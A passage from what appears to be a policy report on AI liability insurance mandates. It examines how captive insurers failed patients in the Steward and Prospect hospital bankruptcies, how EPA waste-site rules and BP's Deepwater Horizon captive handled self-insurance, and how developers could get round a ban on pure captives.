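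Since April 2016, California has required workers' compensation insurers to file side agreements and get approval before using them. A similar rule for AI would depend more heavily on inspections. Shasta Linen complained to the commissioner because its side agreement cost more than it expected, but an AI developer that wanted to keep its own risk would have no reason to complain.

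## Steward and Prospect hospitals: captives that could not pay injured patients

Doctors in Massachusetts must have malpractice insurance, which pays when a doctor's negligence injures someone, to treat patients. Steward Health Care, a large hospital chain, met this requirement for its doctors with a captive in Panama. The captive covered the doctors directly, whereas Lyft's captive backs licensed insurers that owe victims the full policy limit whatever happens to Lyft. When Steward went bankrupt in May 2024, its captive had almost no money. Prospect Medical, another hospital chain, went bankrupt eight months later with a similar problem.

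### What Massachusetts required

A doctor's cover must last until patients can no longer sue, according to a motion the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2024) filed in Steward's bankruptcy that October. An "occurrence" policy meets this rule because it covers any injury that happens while the policy is in force, however late the patient sues. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, so a doctor who gives one up needs "tail" cover for claims that arrive later.

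Patients have three years to sue once they have a claim, but can't sue more than seven years after the treatment. Suppose a surgeon makes a mistake in 2024, and the patient discovers it in 2026 and sues in 2028. The surgeon's 2024 policy has to cover the claim, so a policy that looked fine in 2024 is useless if the insurer has run out of money by 2028.

### How Steward's captive worked

The captive, Tailored Risk Assurance Company (TRACO), covered about 1,400 practitioners. Around 1,200 were doctors Steward employed, and the other 200 were in private practice but affiliated with Steward. Some of them paid for the cover themselves. A Boston doctor told the journalist Maureen Tkacik that TRACO charged about 30% more than other insurers for roughly the same policy.

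According to the state's motion, TRACO had little or no capital of its own, and a malpractice claim went through these steps:

1. A patient won or settled a claim that TRACO covered.
2. TRACO asked Steward for the money.
3. Steward paid the claim.
4. TRACO did not repay Steward in cash. Both companies recorded in their books that TRACO owed Steward the amount.

The state called TRACO "simply a pass-through entity". The state had an interest in making the arrangement look bad, but Steward had described the last step in much the same way in its own court filing, and had admitted that TRACO held little cash.

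Steward also owed money to TRACO. Tkacik reports that TRACO's accounts listed only $5.3 million in liquid assets, alongside $413.3 million in investments and sums due from related companies, which she describes as IOUs from Steward. She attributes the IOUs to nearly eight years of unpaid premiums, at $4.5 million a month. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, citing the Boston Globe, instead reports that Steward used TRACO as "a piggy bank" and took out hundreds of millions of dollars to run its hospitals and buy more of them.

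Whichever account is closer to the truth, the effect on patients was the same as if TRACO had lent its money back to Steward. TRACO appeared to have more than $400 million, but nearly all of that was money Steward had promised to pay, and the promise lost most of its value when Steward went bankrupt. By then TRACO reportedly had $3.5 million left for more than 500 malpractice lawsuits, or about $7,000 per lawsuit for both defence lawyers and any damages.

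Steward told the state that it was setting aside another $1.25 million a month during the bankruptcy for claims against the whole chain. That would have come to a little over $6 million by the end of September 2024. The state replied that claims against doctors in Massachusetts alone had averaged about $8 million a year. It also could not confirm from Steward's monthly reports that the money had been set aside.

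Massachusetts had a stricter rule for workers' compensation. An employer there may self-insure against workers' injuries only if it posts a bond large enough for the claims it expects. Steward had posted a $21.95 million bond that covered claims from 2023 and earlier years. According to the state, Steward never posted one for 2024, although it had told the bankruptcy court that it had. Workers hurt in 2024 therefore had only Steward's promise to pay, with no outside company backing it as there was for earlier claims. Patients with malpractice claims seem to have had no bond for either year.

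### Patients and doctors who relied on TRACO

Yani Rodriguez, a 35-year-old factory worker, died in a Steward hospital in Miami in September 2022, days after giving birth. In January 2024, on the day the trial was due to start, the hospital's lawyers offered her family $4 million, the most that its malpractice policy covered. The family never received the first instalment, which was due in May, the month Steward filed for bankruptcy.

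At a hearing that August, a lawyer asked the bankruptcy judge, Christopher Lopez, to make Steward pay its premiums so that TRACO could pay the family. Failing that, the lawyer wanted a petition to liquidate TRACO. Lopez agreed to neither request. According to Tkacik, the judge said the law gave him no authority to force Steward to pay anyone when it owed billions to thousands of creditors.

Doctors were exposed too. Michael Steller, who had worked for Steward, faced a malpractice trial in October 2024. A few days before the trial, TRACO and Steller's lawyer settled the case for $250,000. TRACO then told Steller it had no funds to pay. Steller asked the court to cancel the settlement because he had never signed it or promised to pay it himself. In December 2025 a Massachusetts judge enforced it because Steller had given TRACO the authority to settle for him (Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's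 *Negligence* (2025)). The judge sympathised with Steller, who had "diligently paid his insurance premiums", and noted that he could still sue TRACO.

The judge also described TRACO as solvent because it had not filed for bankruptcy. That test would be of little use in an AI insurance mandate, because a captive can go years without filing for bankruptcy even when it can't pay a $250,000 claim.

### TRACO's claims against Steward

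In December 2024 TRACO sued Steward in the bankruptcy court. According to ION Analytics' *TRACO files complaint against Steward Health Care*, TRACO alleged that Steward had paid none of its 2024 premiums, about $3.5 million a month, even though the court had authorised the payments. TRACO also demanded $72 million from the 2023 sale of its stake in a Utah hospital, and its share of the proceeds from a hospital in Odessa, Texas, of which it had owned 12.36%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Steward insurer pushes court to demand payment from system* reports the same demands.

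The $72 million would have paid the Rodriguez settlement 18 times over. But the claim also shows that TRACO had invested part of its money in hospitals that its parent company ran, so its investments and its IOUs both depended on that company.

An outside insurer would probably have cancelled the cover or sued long before $413.3 million was overdue. TRACO had less reason to, because the people behind it also ran Steward. Ralph de la Torre, Steward's founder and chief executive, had incorporated TRACO in Panama with Ruben King-Shaw, who joined Steward's board. InsuranceNewsNet's *Steward faces in-house tussle with insurer of malpractice* notes that both men had only recently left top executive jobs at Steward when TRACO sued.

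None of the reports cited here mentions a ruling on TRACO's lawsuit, or on the state's request that Steward buy seven years of tail cover for its Massachusetts practitioners. In July 2025 Lopez approved a plan to liquidate Steward and set up a trust to pursue money for creditors. He said the trust's claims could yield more than $2 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Steward Health Wins Court Approval of Bankruptcy Wind-Down Plan* (2025)). Lawyers and advisers had asked for $304 million in fees, and TRACO and Massachusetts objected (Bloomberg Law's *Large Firms Defend $304 Million in Fees in Steward Health Bankruptcy* (2025)).

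### Why the outside insurers refused to pay

For the largest claims, Steward also had "excess" insurers, outside companies that would pay the part above TRACO's share. They have refused to pay a family in Utah because TRACO has not paid its share first.

In October 2019, 19-year-old Anyssa Zancanella went into labour while visiting the Salt Lake City area. Her family looked online for the nearest hospital and took her to one that Steward owned (Cowboy State Daily's *Judge Awards Nearly $1 Billion To Rock Springs Family* (2025)). According to medical records and testimony, inexperienced nurses gave her too much of a labour-inducing drug and ignored signs that the baby was in distress, while the doctor on call dozed nearby. The baby suffered brain damage and will probably be disabled for life.

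Steward's lawyers had withdrawn from the case after the company stopped paying them, so only the family presented evidence. In August 2025 the judge ordered Steward to pay $951 million, according to *Steward ordered to pay nearly $1B in Utah malpractice case* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). Utah caps damages for pain and suffering, and in October the judge set the final award at $543.2 million. ProPublica ranks it among the largest malpractice awards in the state's history. A proper defence might have reduced the award. Liability insurers normally pay for lawyers as well as damages, so an empty captive can leave a company without money for either.

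The family's lawyer, David Creasy, expects it could take years to settle who pays. The outside insurers' limits are not public and may be far below $543.2 million. Even so, these insurers are probably the family's best hope of a large payment soon.

A small shortfall in a captive's funds can block a much larger payment from an outside insurer. Suppose a captive must pay the first $5 million of a claim and an outside insurer must pay the next $20 million. A court awards a patient $25 million, but the captive has only $1 million. If the outside insurer's contract requires it to pay only after the captive has paid its full share, the patient receives $1 million and loses the other $24 million because the captive was $4 million short.

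The insurer can argue that it never agreed to replace the captive. It may have charged less because the captive was going to pay the first $5 million and so had a reason to contest weak claims. That is a fair reason for the insurer not to pay the captive's $5 million, but a much weaker one for withholding the other $20 million, which it would have owed if the captive had been solvent. But the wording of the contract decides what the insurer owes.

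### Prospect's promise of $7.5 million per claim

Prospect grew from a small California company into a chain of 17 hospitals in six states. It agreed to cover malpractice claims against its hospitals and many of its doctors. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, it promised to pay up to $7.5 million per lawsuit before any outside insurer had to contribute.

ProPublica describes this as Prospect's own promise and found no sign in court filings that Prospect had set money aside for it. *Waterbury Hospital wrongful death suit stalls amid former owner's insurance snafu* (Klein, 2026) reports that a captive in the Cayman Islands had to make these payments for the three Connecticut hospitals, but Prospect had put far too little money into it. In Pennsylvania, a second captive, licensed in Vermont, had to pay the first $500,000 of each claim, but for cases filed after October 2020 it owed nothing until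 Prospect itself had paid $250,000. Prospect seems to have underfunded that captive too, though nobody has established by how much.

When Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, more than 300 lawsuits seeking over $800 million in total were pending. They sought an average of up to about $2.7 million each, well below $7.5 million. Many patients in Connecticut and Rhode Island would therefore have depended entirely on Prospect and its captive, even if the outside insurers had been willing to pay.

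One of the lawsuits concerns Bob Dorn, a 75-year-old with severe dementia who could not chew. His widow alleges that in March 2022, staff at a Prospect hospital in Connecticut sedated him and left him alone with solid food. He choked, never regained consciousness and died. Lawyers for Prospect and the emergency-room doctors deny negligence. His widow sued in 2024, and a few months later the bankruptcy stopped her case along with all the others.

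The lack of money became clear when the judge let the lawsuits continue in October 2025. The outside insurers had already refused to contribute to settlements. They said their contracts required them to pay only after Prospect had paid its entire share. Steward's outside insurers are making the same argument in Utah.

Doctors again lacked the cover their employer had promised. John Horan, a 69-year-old family doctor in Rhode Island, had sold his practice to Prospect in 2016. In 2022 a dead patient's family sued him, alleging that he had failed to diagnose her lung cancer, which he denies. In December 2025 his lawyer told him that Prospect would not pay for his defence, and Horan has since met a bankruptcy lawyer. Some patients' lawyers now turn down new cases against Prospect, because they earn a fee only if their client collects.

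### The captive's liquidation and the reinsurers' offer

Prospect's Cayman captive, Connecticut Healthcare Insurance Company, went into liquidation in the spring of 2026. It asked the Texas bankruptcy court to recognise the Cayman proceedings, which involved a $26 million payment to Prospect (Lever (2026), in *Prospect Medical Captive Insurer Files Ch. 15 In Texas*). Recognition generally stops creditors from suing a foreign company in American courts while its liquidation continues abroad. The judge granted recognition in June, but in "a narrower order" than the captive had wanted, according to the docket that ElevenFlo (2026) publishes.

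A group of reinsurers offered $26.2 million to settle all the outstanding claims, less than 2% of the up to $1.5 billion that Prospect had estimated was at stake. Patients often sue for more than they could win, so the offer looks somewhat better compared with what courts might award. But if 300 patients shared it equally, each would get only about $87,000 before paying their lawyers.

Patients objected that the deal would take away their guaranteed right to pursue the insurers, Law360's *Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc* reports. Thomas Marrion, a lawyer who teaches at the University of Connecticut, told Klein there was no evidence that $26 million was the most the reinsurers could afford. But the reinsurers have a strong negotiating position, because they may owe nothing if they are right about their contracts. In late August the two sides were still talking, and the court had not approved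 a settlement.

The lawyers, bankers and other professionals working on Prospect's bankruptcy had billed more than $79.5 million by the end of June, about three times what the reinsurers offered. Klein reports that these professionals are being paid in full. Injured patients rank with Prospect's ordinary unpaid suppliers, who can expect a small fraction of what they are owed.

### What the former owners say

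Investors had taken large sums out of both chains before they failed. The private equity firm Cerberus backed Steward in 2010 and left in 2021 with a reported profit of $800 million. Another private equity firm, Leonard Green & Partners, bought control of Prospect in 2010. Over the next decade, the firm and Prospect's founders, Sam Lee and David Topper, took $658 million in fees and dividends for themselves and other investors.

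In November 2025 a committee of Steward's creditors sued de la Torre and more than a dozen other people and companies, alleging that they had plundered TRACO's reserves. De la Torre and other defendants deny the allegations. The lawsuit does not name Cerberus as a defendant, and Cerberus attributes Steward's problems overwhelmingly to the years after it left.

Prospect has denied misconduct and negligent care. Leonard Green disputed the conclusions of a US Senate report on Prospect but did not answer ProPublica's questions. Topper declined to comment, and ProPublica could not reach Lee. The bankruptcy court has approved $10 million to pursue claims against Prospect's former leaders. A lawyer for the creditors hopes to recover hundreds of millions of dollars, but patients would have to share any money recovered with thousands of others.

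Hospitals without private equity owners can also have underfunded captives. In July 2026, executives at Nassau University Medical Center, a public hospital on Long Island, announced that its Cayman captive was $110 million short of what it needed for malpractice claims (Newsday's *Why is NUMC using captive insurance set up in the Cayman Islands?* (2026)).

### What regulators could do, and what has changed

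States usually require commercial insurers to file audited accounts showing that they can pay malpractice claims. These insurers must also contribute to a guaranty fund, which pays part of the claims if one of them fails. No such fund covered patients of Steward and Prospect.

Insurance regulators in three states told ProPublica they had limited authority over companies that self-insure. Connecticut's department said state law let hospitals self-insure for malpractice and did not make the department responsible for "solvency oversight". Pennsylvania's said it had no power over Prospect's captives because they were in Vermont and the Cayman Islands. Prospect had chosen its captives' regulators by choosing where to base them, as Microsoft had with its own captive.

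Rhode Island had more power but did not use it. A hospital company there needs approval to self-insure and must send the state financial information every year. Prospect had sent none since 2019, but it self-insured until 2025. State records show no action against it. Better rules might have helped patients in Connecticut, but protecting patients in Rhode Island also required regulators to notice that five years of filings were missing.

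In April 2026 members of Rhode Island's House introduced a bill that would close much of the gap. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Insurance* (2026), no malpractice cover would count towards a doctor's or hospital's licence unless the state's Department of Business Regulation had approved it. A hospital that wanted to self-insure would have to do so through a captive or similar company that the state regulates as an insurer. It would also have to prove that:

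- the captive could pay claims under reasonably foreseeable bad conditions;
- the captive and its reserves would survive the hospital's bankruptcy; and
- if the captive was outside Rhode Island, the department could see all its records on demand.

TRACO would have failed the second test, because its main asset was a debt owed by its parent, which went bankrupt and could not repay it. The bill does not directly address outside insurers that refuse to pay their layer of a claim when the captive below them has run out of money, though it would let the department limit deductibles.

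The bill went to a committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *RI H8401* (2026) shows no progress since. In May the state Senate created a commission on malpractice to study costs and doctor shortages, not whether self-insured hospitals can pay (Rhode Island Senate's *Creating a Special Legislative Commission* (2026)).

A Connecticut law of May 2026 bans deals in which a hospital sells its property and rents it back, and requires hospitals to declare each year that private equity firms do not control them (Robinson Cole's *Connecticut Heightens Scrutiny of Private Equity in Healthcare* (2026)). The law may make it harder for investors to strip a hospital of cash, but it does not regulate malpractice reserves. The state had loosened its captive law in 2025, before the scale of Prospect's shortfall came to light. The changes allow new types of captive and let existing captives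 become protected cells if the insurance commissioner agrees (Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Updates Its Captive Insurance Law* (2025)).

### How an AI developer's position differs

Steward had $9 billion of debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Insurance Journal, and Prospect's owners had left it short of money for staff and supplies. The richest AI developers are in much better financial shape. Anthropic, for example, could pay the whole Utah award with less than half of 1% of its cash. As long as a parent company is that rich, victims can collect even if its captive has no money.

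For a time, Steward paid patients' claims, so TRACO's lack of money did not affect them. That may be why so few people noticed it. A regulator who checked only whether a developer's captive had paid its past claims could also fail to notice that the captive lacked the money to pay future ones.

The hospital chains went bankrupt mainly because of debt and payments to investors, not malpractice claims, but the collapse still left injured patients unpaid. An accident covered by an AI developer's captive could itself bankrupt the developer. Steward's troubles built up over years, which gave officials time to ask about TRACO's money, but a single catastrophe could take a developer from rich to insolvent. The victims might then have to share what was left with very large creditors, such as the developer's suppliers of computing power.

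Outside cover above the captive might not help injured patients either. Under contracts like those Prospect's reinsurers say they signed, a small shortfall in the captive could hold up all of that cover.

Businesses that use a developer's models could end up in Steller's position. If they rely on the developer's captive to pay for harm the model causes, and the captive has no money, they may have to pay injured people themselves and try to recover the money in the developer's bankruptcy.

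## Waste sites and the Deepwater Horizon: pollution rules that accept self-insurance

Steward's and Prospect's patients went unpaid because the captives' parents were bankrupt. BP was solvent when one of its oil wells blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and it paid tens of billions of dollars even though its captive covered only a small part of the cost. The spill is therefore a good test of whether a rich company can safely insure itself. US hazardous-waste rules also accept self-insurance, and federal auditors have examined how well captives work under them.

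### How a waste site proves it can pay

Owners of hazardous-waste sites used to abandon them and leave the damage to others. Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now requires private owners to prove they can pay for closing a site safely. Landfill owners must also show they can look after the site for 30 years afterwards. Separately, owners must prove they can compensate people injured by the waste.

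Every landfill eventually fills up and has to be closed, so the main uncertainty is whether the owner will still have the money to close it when that happens.

The table lists the kinds of proof the EPA accepts for closure costs. The ratings come from *Environmental Liabilities* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Proof | Who pays if the owner is bankrupt | Risk to the government | Cost to the owner |
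|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The trust, from whatever the owner has paid in | Low | High |
| Letter of credit | The bank | Low | High |
| Surety bond | The surety | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Insurance | The insurer | Varies; can be higher with a captive | Moderate; can be lower with a captive |
| Corporate financial test | Nobody | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
| Guarantee from a parent or affiliate | The guarantor, if it is solvent | Among the highest | Among the lowest |

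The financial test openly allows self-insurance. A company's tangible net worth must be at least $10 million and at least six times its expected closure costs, and the company must have either a good bond rating or healthy financial ratios. It must pass the test again every year. A company that expects to spend $13.3 million on closure would need a tangible net worth of about $80 million.

### What auditors found about captives

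The EPA Office of Inspector General's *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001) examined a sample of 187 closed hazardous-waste sites in nine states. About 3% of the sampled sites relied on captives, which suggests around 11 such sites across the nine states. Estimated costs at the sites using captives averaged $13.3 million, twice the average for sites that used the financial test or a guarantee. Large national waste companies owned the captives.

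The inspector general concluded that these policies did not give adequate assurance. The public has to pay for closure only if the owner and its insurer both fail. Suppose the owner has a 5% chance of failing and an outside insurer has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the insurer is instead a captive that always fails when the owner does, the chance is 5%, or one in 20.

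A captive might fail with its parent if the parent owes it money. Such a debt made up a significant part of the assets of one large waste company's captive, as it did with Steward's captive. The report did not name the waste company.

A company too weak to pass the financial test could also get around it by buying a policy from its own captive. The state would then not carry out the yearly review of the company's finances that came with the test.

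The captive policies in the sample also broke an EPA rule that a policy must be transferable to a new owner if the site is sold. A pure captive normally cannot insure a company outside its parent's group. Some states had rejected captives partly for this reason, while officials in others seemed unaware of the problem. One state had accepted a policy without knowing that a captive had issued it, because insurance certificates did not have to show this. State officials also could not tell whether any of the licensed insurers were fronting for captives.

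Outside cover could also fail the independence test. One surety backed about two-thirds of a national waste company's obligations. When the Treasury removed the surety from its approved list, the waste company had to look for replacement bonds at much higher prices. The waste company went bankrupt shortly afterwards, and the inspector general thought the search may have contributed.

### What happened to the recommendations

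The inspector general recommended guidance rather than a ban on captives. The guidance would tell states to check that each policy met the rules and to ask the insurer's home regulator whether a new owner could take over the policy. The EPA agreed, but four years later it had not issued specific guidance on insurance, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Continued EPA Leadership Will Support State Needs for Information and Guidance* (2005). By then, 13 states refused to accept captives.

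GAO reached a similar view in 2005, writing that a captive "is not a true third-party provider of assurance". It recommended that the EPA re-evaluate the kinds of proof it accepts, including captives, and consider whether its staff had the expertise to oversee them.

There was little evidence that captives had left others to pay for clean-up. The 2005 follow-up found no specific case in which a captive had failed to pay for closure. Interviewees named 21 problem sites, but financial assurance was the main problem at only three. The EPA also told GAO that one of its regional offices had reviewed more than $1.4 billion of agreed clean-up work at 93 sites and found that companies had defaulted on less than $9 million.

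This record is somewhat reassuring, but the EPA had no national data on which companies used captives, and few sites in the 2001 sample used them. Clean-ups can also take decades, so a captive that looked sound in 2005 might not yet have had to pay its largest bills.

A panel of outside experts that advises the EPA was more favourable to captives. The Environmental Financial Advisory Board's *EFAB Report on the Use of Captive Insurance as Financial Assurance Tool* (2007) would treat a captive like any other insurer if its domicile supervised it as strictly as Vermont does. It recommended that the EPA accept a captive's policy only if one of these conditions held:

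- the parent or another responsible affiliate passed the financial test and guaranteed the captive's obligations without conditions;
- that affiliate had an investment-grade credit rating; or
- the captive itself had a rating of "secure" or better from a firm such as AM Best, which reviewed it every year.

The first two conditions would at least stop a weak company from using a captive to avoid the financial test. But they rely on the parent's wealth, so the captive adds little to what the parent could promise directly.

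The EPA said it would consider the recommendations. The federal rule still seems to allow captives. For injury cover, it requires an insurer that is licensed, or eligible as a surplus lines insurer, in at least one state, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A captive with a Vermont licence could plausibly meet that requirement.

Enforcement has been a larger problem than captives. A later inspector general report found that $577 million of financial assurance had expired and more than $6 billion was insufficient or missing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *EPA Lacks Control Over Site Cleanup Programs*. The EPA disputed how the inspector general portrayed the risk from gaps in its data.

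BP was among the companies that fell short. In EPA's *BP Financial Assurance Settlement* (2011), several BP subsidiaries agreed to pay a $426,500 penalty for inadequate assurance at waste sites, injection wells and old mines. They also replaced about $248 million of that assurance, mostly with letters of credit, trusts and insurance. GAO put the fee for a letter of credit at up to 1% of the amount guaranteed. At 1%, letters of credit for the full $248 million would have cost about $2.5 million, almost six times the penalty. An AI insurance mandate with penalties this small would give developers little reason to comply.

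### What BP's captive covered

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. BP operated the well, and Transocean owned the rig. Oil poured into the Gulf for nearly three months.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the operator of an offshore well to prove it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil it might spill in the worst case. The operator could prove this with insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own finances, so a company as rich as BP did not need an outside insurer. The law also capped damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. BP promised to pay legitimate claims above the cap.

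BP's captive in Guernsey, Jupiter Insurance, would pay up to $700 million for one event. About three-quarters of its premiums were for damage to BP's own property and interruptions to its business, according to Business Insurance's *BP can tap captive for $700M in loss of rig* (2010). That cover would help BP but not a fishing business that had lost a season's income.

Jupiter was much better funded than Steward's captive. It had about $6 billion in capital at the end of 2009, more than eight times the $700 million maximum it could owe for one event. It bought no reinsurance, so BP's group bore everything Jupiter paid. BP also bore any losses above the $700 million limit.

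Sources differ on how much Jupiter actually lost. CMS's *Energy captive insurance companies under pressure* reports that Jupiter is believed to have paid $700 million, while Insurance Insider's *BP doubles captive loss limit after $590mn Deepwater hit* puts the loss at $590 million in its title.

BP had little outside insurance for the spill. Milliman's *Deepwater Horizon torrent of oil flood of insurance issues* calls BP "essentially self-insured", though the company had some cover through Lloyd's of London. Outside insurers also insured BP's directors and officers (ProgramBusiness' *BP's Directors and Officers Insurers Facing Major Claims Exposure* (2010)), but such policies cover lawsuits over how leaders run a company, not damage to beaches.

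BP tried to collect another $750 million under Transocean's insurance. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim because the insurance did not cover BP for pollution from beneath the surface, the Texas Tribune reports.

### What the spill cost and who paid

By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, close to an early estimate of $70 billion (Insurance Times' *BP’s captive won’t cover costs*). Jupiter's $700 million limit was about 1% of BP's total. The maximum amount the Oil Pollution Act required an operator to prove it could pay was less than a quarter of 1% of the total.

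BP announced a $20 billion claims fund in June 2010, to be built up over three and a half years. It paid most of the cost from its own resources. It also settled with other companies involved, including MOEX, which owned 10% of the well (Insurance Post's *BP reaches settlement on Deepwater Horizon accident*), and later Halliburton and Transocean (Fortune's *BP settles oil spill-related claims with Halliburton, Transocean* (2015)).

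Victims therefore still had a payer, even though BP was self-insured. A requirement to buy outside insurance would have done less for them, because insurers would not have sold anything close to $65 billion of cover. Alan Fleming, a former head of the British risk managers' association Airmic, told Insurance Times that BP had moved away from outside insurers partly because they lacked the capacity for this kind of environmental loss.

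### What the credit ratings showed

Jupiter had the kind of credit rating the EPA's advisory board wanted captives to have. In January 2010, AM Best affirmed Jupiter's A+ rating but warned that a large loss could hurt its earnings. In June, AM Best and Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded Jupiter because they did not know how badly the spill would hurt BP.

Five years before the Deepwater Horizon spill, S&P gave Jupiter the same rating as BP because Jupiter was BP's captive (Claims Journal's *S&P Affirms Jupiter’s ‘AA+’ Rating; BP Absorbs Hurricane Losses* (2005)). Steven Chirico of AM Best denied that a captive's rating depends entirely on its parent. Even so, if the rating falls only after the parent has a disaster, regulators learn of the problem too late to ask for other security.

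BP kept using captives. It more than doubled the amount Jupiter would pay for one event, and in 2011 it formed another captive, Saturn, in Vermont. Jupiter reinsures Saturn (Captive International's *AM Best rates BP's captive insurer and reinsurer*). BP owns both companies, but a regulator who saw a Vermont insurer with a well-rated reinsurer in Guernsey might think an outsider was bearing the risk.

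### Does bearing the whole loss make a company careful?

Chirico argues that retaining risk gives a company a good reason to avoid accidents, because it keeps the money it would have spent on premiums if it has no losses. Chirico says of a company that does have a loss, "you're going to pay for it severely".

Suppose an oil company has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $65 billion spill, so its expected loss is $65 million a year. A better safety system would halve the risk. How much the company would pay for that system depends on how much of the loss it would bear:

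| Company | Most it would pay each year for the safety system |
|---|---|
| Self-insured, with enough money to pay $65 billion | $32.5 million |
| Self-insured, with only $5 billion to lose | $2.5 million |
| Fully insured, with a premium that ignores safety | Nothing |
| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects safety | $32.5 million |

A rich self-insurer has as much reason to be careful as a company with a perfectly informed insurer. It has far more reason than a company whose insurer cannot judge how safe it is, which is the problem Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

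One objection is that the spill happened even though BP stood to lose tens of billions of dollars. A careful company can be unlucky, so one accident proves little by itself. But BP and MOEX both accepted the findings of a presidential commission that blamed oversights and outright mistakes by multiple parties, and some of those mistakes were presumably avoidable.

The calculation in the table treats a company as one person who knows the odds. In practice, an engineer or manager who saves a day of drilling may get credit for it immediately, while shareholders bear most of the cost of a blowout. The contractors on a rig may also expect the operator to pay for most of the damage. And a company can underestimate the danger. Jupiter made about $500 million in 2009 and spent less than 20% of its premiums on claims, but a company can learn little from good years like that about a disaster that might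 happen once in a thousand years.

AI developers face similar problems. A team that releases a model early may win customers for its company within weeks, while a catastrophe may never come. Trout's argument about overconfidence also applies.

### Would an outside insurer have prevented the spill?

An outside insurer with a lot of money at stake might have questioned how BP was drilling the well. No insurer had taken on BP's main pollution risk, so none had a strong reason to do so.

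But the project did have some outside insurers. Early reports cited by Milliman suggested that the companies directly involved had $1.4 billion of insurance between them. Those insurers had some reason to care about safety on the rig, and the explosion still happened. However, they had much less at stake than BP, and some may have covered only the rig or its crew.

No one can know whether an insurer with, say, $1 billion at stake on pollution from the well would have spotted the danger, but it could have asked about the well's design without sharing BP's interest in finishing quickly. BP could have bought this cover and still borne most of a $65 billion loss itself, so it would have kept nearly all its own reason to be careful. Similarly, energy companies' captives typically pass catastrophe risk above the first $100 million or $200 million to reinsurers, according to Insurance Times.

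The BP case therefore supports letting a rich company keep a large share of its risk, but it gives weaker support for letting the company keep all of that risk. Even a layer of outside cover too small to pay for the whole disaster can give someone outside the company a reason to inspect it.

### If the operator had been poorer

BP could pay because it was one of the world's largest companies. Even so, its shares had lost almost half their value by June 2010, and AM Best said the ultimate effect on the company was impossible to assess.

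If an operator worth $5 billion had caused the same spill, it could have paid less than 8% of the cost. Partners and contractors might have paid some of the rest, but governments and victims would probably have borne most of it. The operator could still have met the Oil Pollution Act's $150 million requirement, because that is only 3% of its worth.

Such an operator would also have had much less reason to prevent the spill, as the table shows. A rule that accepts self-insurance from anyone who can pay a small fixed amount treats this operator and BP alike, even though they have very different incentives.

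### How a frontier AI developer compares with BP

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to the analysis of its 2026 prospectus cited earlier. The table compares that sum with losses of different sizes.

| Loss | Share of Anthropic's $131 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, the property damage that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's model bill | Less than 1% |
| $20 billion, the size of BP's claims fund | 15% |
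| $65 billion, the cost of the BP spill | 50% |
| $200 billion | 153% |

On these figures, Anthropic could pay for a disaster as costly as the BP spill. OpenAI might have had more trouble doing so in October 2025, when it had roughly $60 billion of investors' money. Smaller developers have far too little money to cover such a disaster.

Anthropic would still be in a weaker position than BP in some ways. Its suppliers of computing power could have a claim on much of the same money. BP also had years to pay, and it could keep selling oil and gas from its other wells. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, its developer might have to withdraw the model, and customers and investors might leave, which would reduce its income just as the claims arrived.

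The financial test for waste sites gives a rough idea of how much wealth a cautious regulator might want a company to have. It requires a net worth of six times expected costs, which for a $65 billion obligation would be $390 billion, about three times Anthropic's cash. The comparison is imperfect because the test covers fairly predictable closure costs and measures net worth rather than cash. But a company can have enough money to pay for a disaster today and still fall far short of the margin this test requires.

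The incentive argument also weakens as the possible loss grows. If a catastrophe cost $500 billion, a developer with $131 billion would bear at most 26% of it. The developer would lose no more than in a $131 billion disaster, so it would have no financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduced losses above that amount. Ordinary insurance could not cover the rest, since insurers are reluctant to sell even $500 million of cover to one developer.

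## Rules that would keep real risk transfer in an AI insurance mandate

The simplest way to stop developers from insuring themselves is to not count cover from captives towards a mandate. Trout proposes banning pure captives as part of a stricter mandate. A ban alone would be easy to evade, because fronting, protected cells and side agreements can all leave the loss with the developer. Supply would also fall short, because outside insurers do not want to sell as much cover as Trout would require.

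### Trout's restrictive mandate

Trout expects large developers to use their captives under a permissive mandate. He prefers the opposite kind, which would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against catastrophic risks that lawmakers name. Their coverage limits would have to be about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude the threats they usually leave out, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. The insurer would need a strong credit rating, such as an A from AM Best, and a pure captive would not qualify.

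These conditions support each other. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on a single customer has strong reason to assess the risk before claims arrive, and one with only a handful of customers can study each closely. The rating requirement makes it harder for the insurer to give in if developers press for a low price.

At the rates Trout estimates for smaller policies, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. The true price could be quite different, but $200 million is only about 0.15% of Anthropic's cash on hand.

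Supply is the harder problem, because Trout expects insurers to sell little coverage beyond $500 million, a quarter of what the mandate would require. He intends this gap to push developers or insurers to create a new, specialised insurer, and accepts that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

### Four ways round a ban

If a law required $2 billion of cover from an A-rated insurer and banned pure captives, but had no other safeguards, a solvent developer could still end up paying nearly all of a $2 billion claim.

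| Arrangement | How it gets past the ban | Developer's share of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer fronts for the developer's captive, and the developer guarantees the captive's debts | The captive only reinsures the policy | $2 billion |
| A cell company issues the policy, and the developer promises to fund its cell | The developer does not own the insurer | $2 billion |
| A captive with $2 billion of capital sells 5% of its shares to an outside investor | The law may define a pure captive as one with a single owner | $1.9 billion |
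| An unrelated insurer issues the policy, and the developer separately promises to repay any claims | There is no captive | $2 billion |

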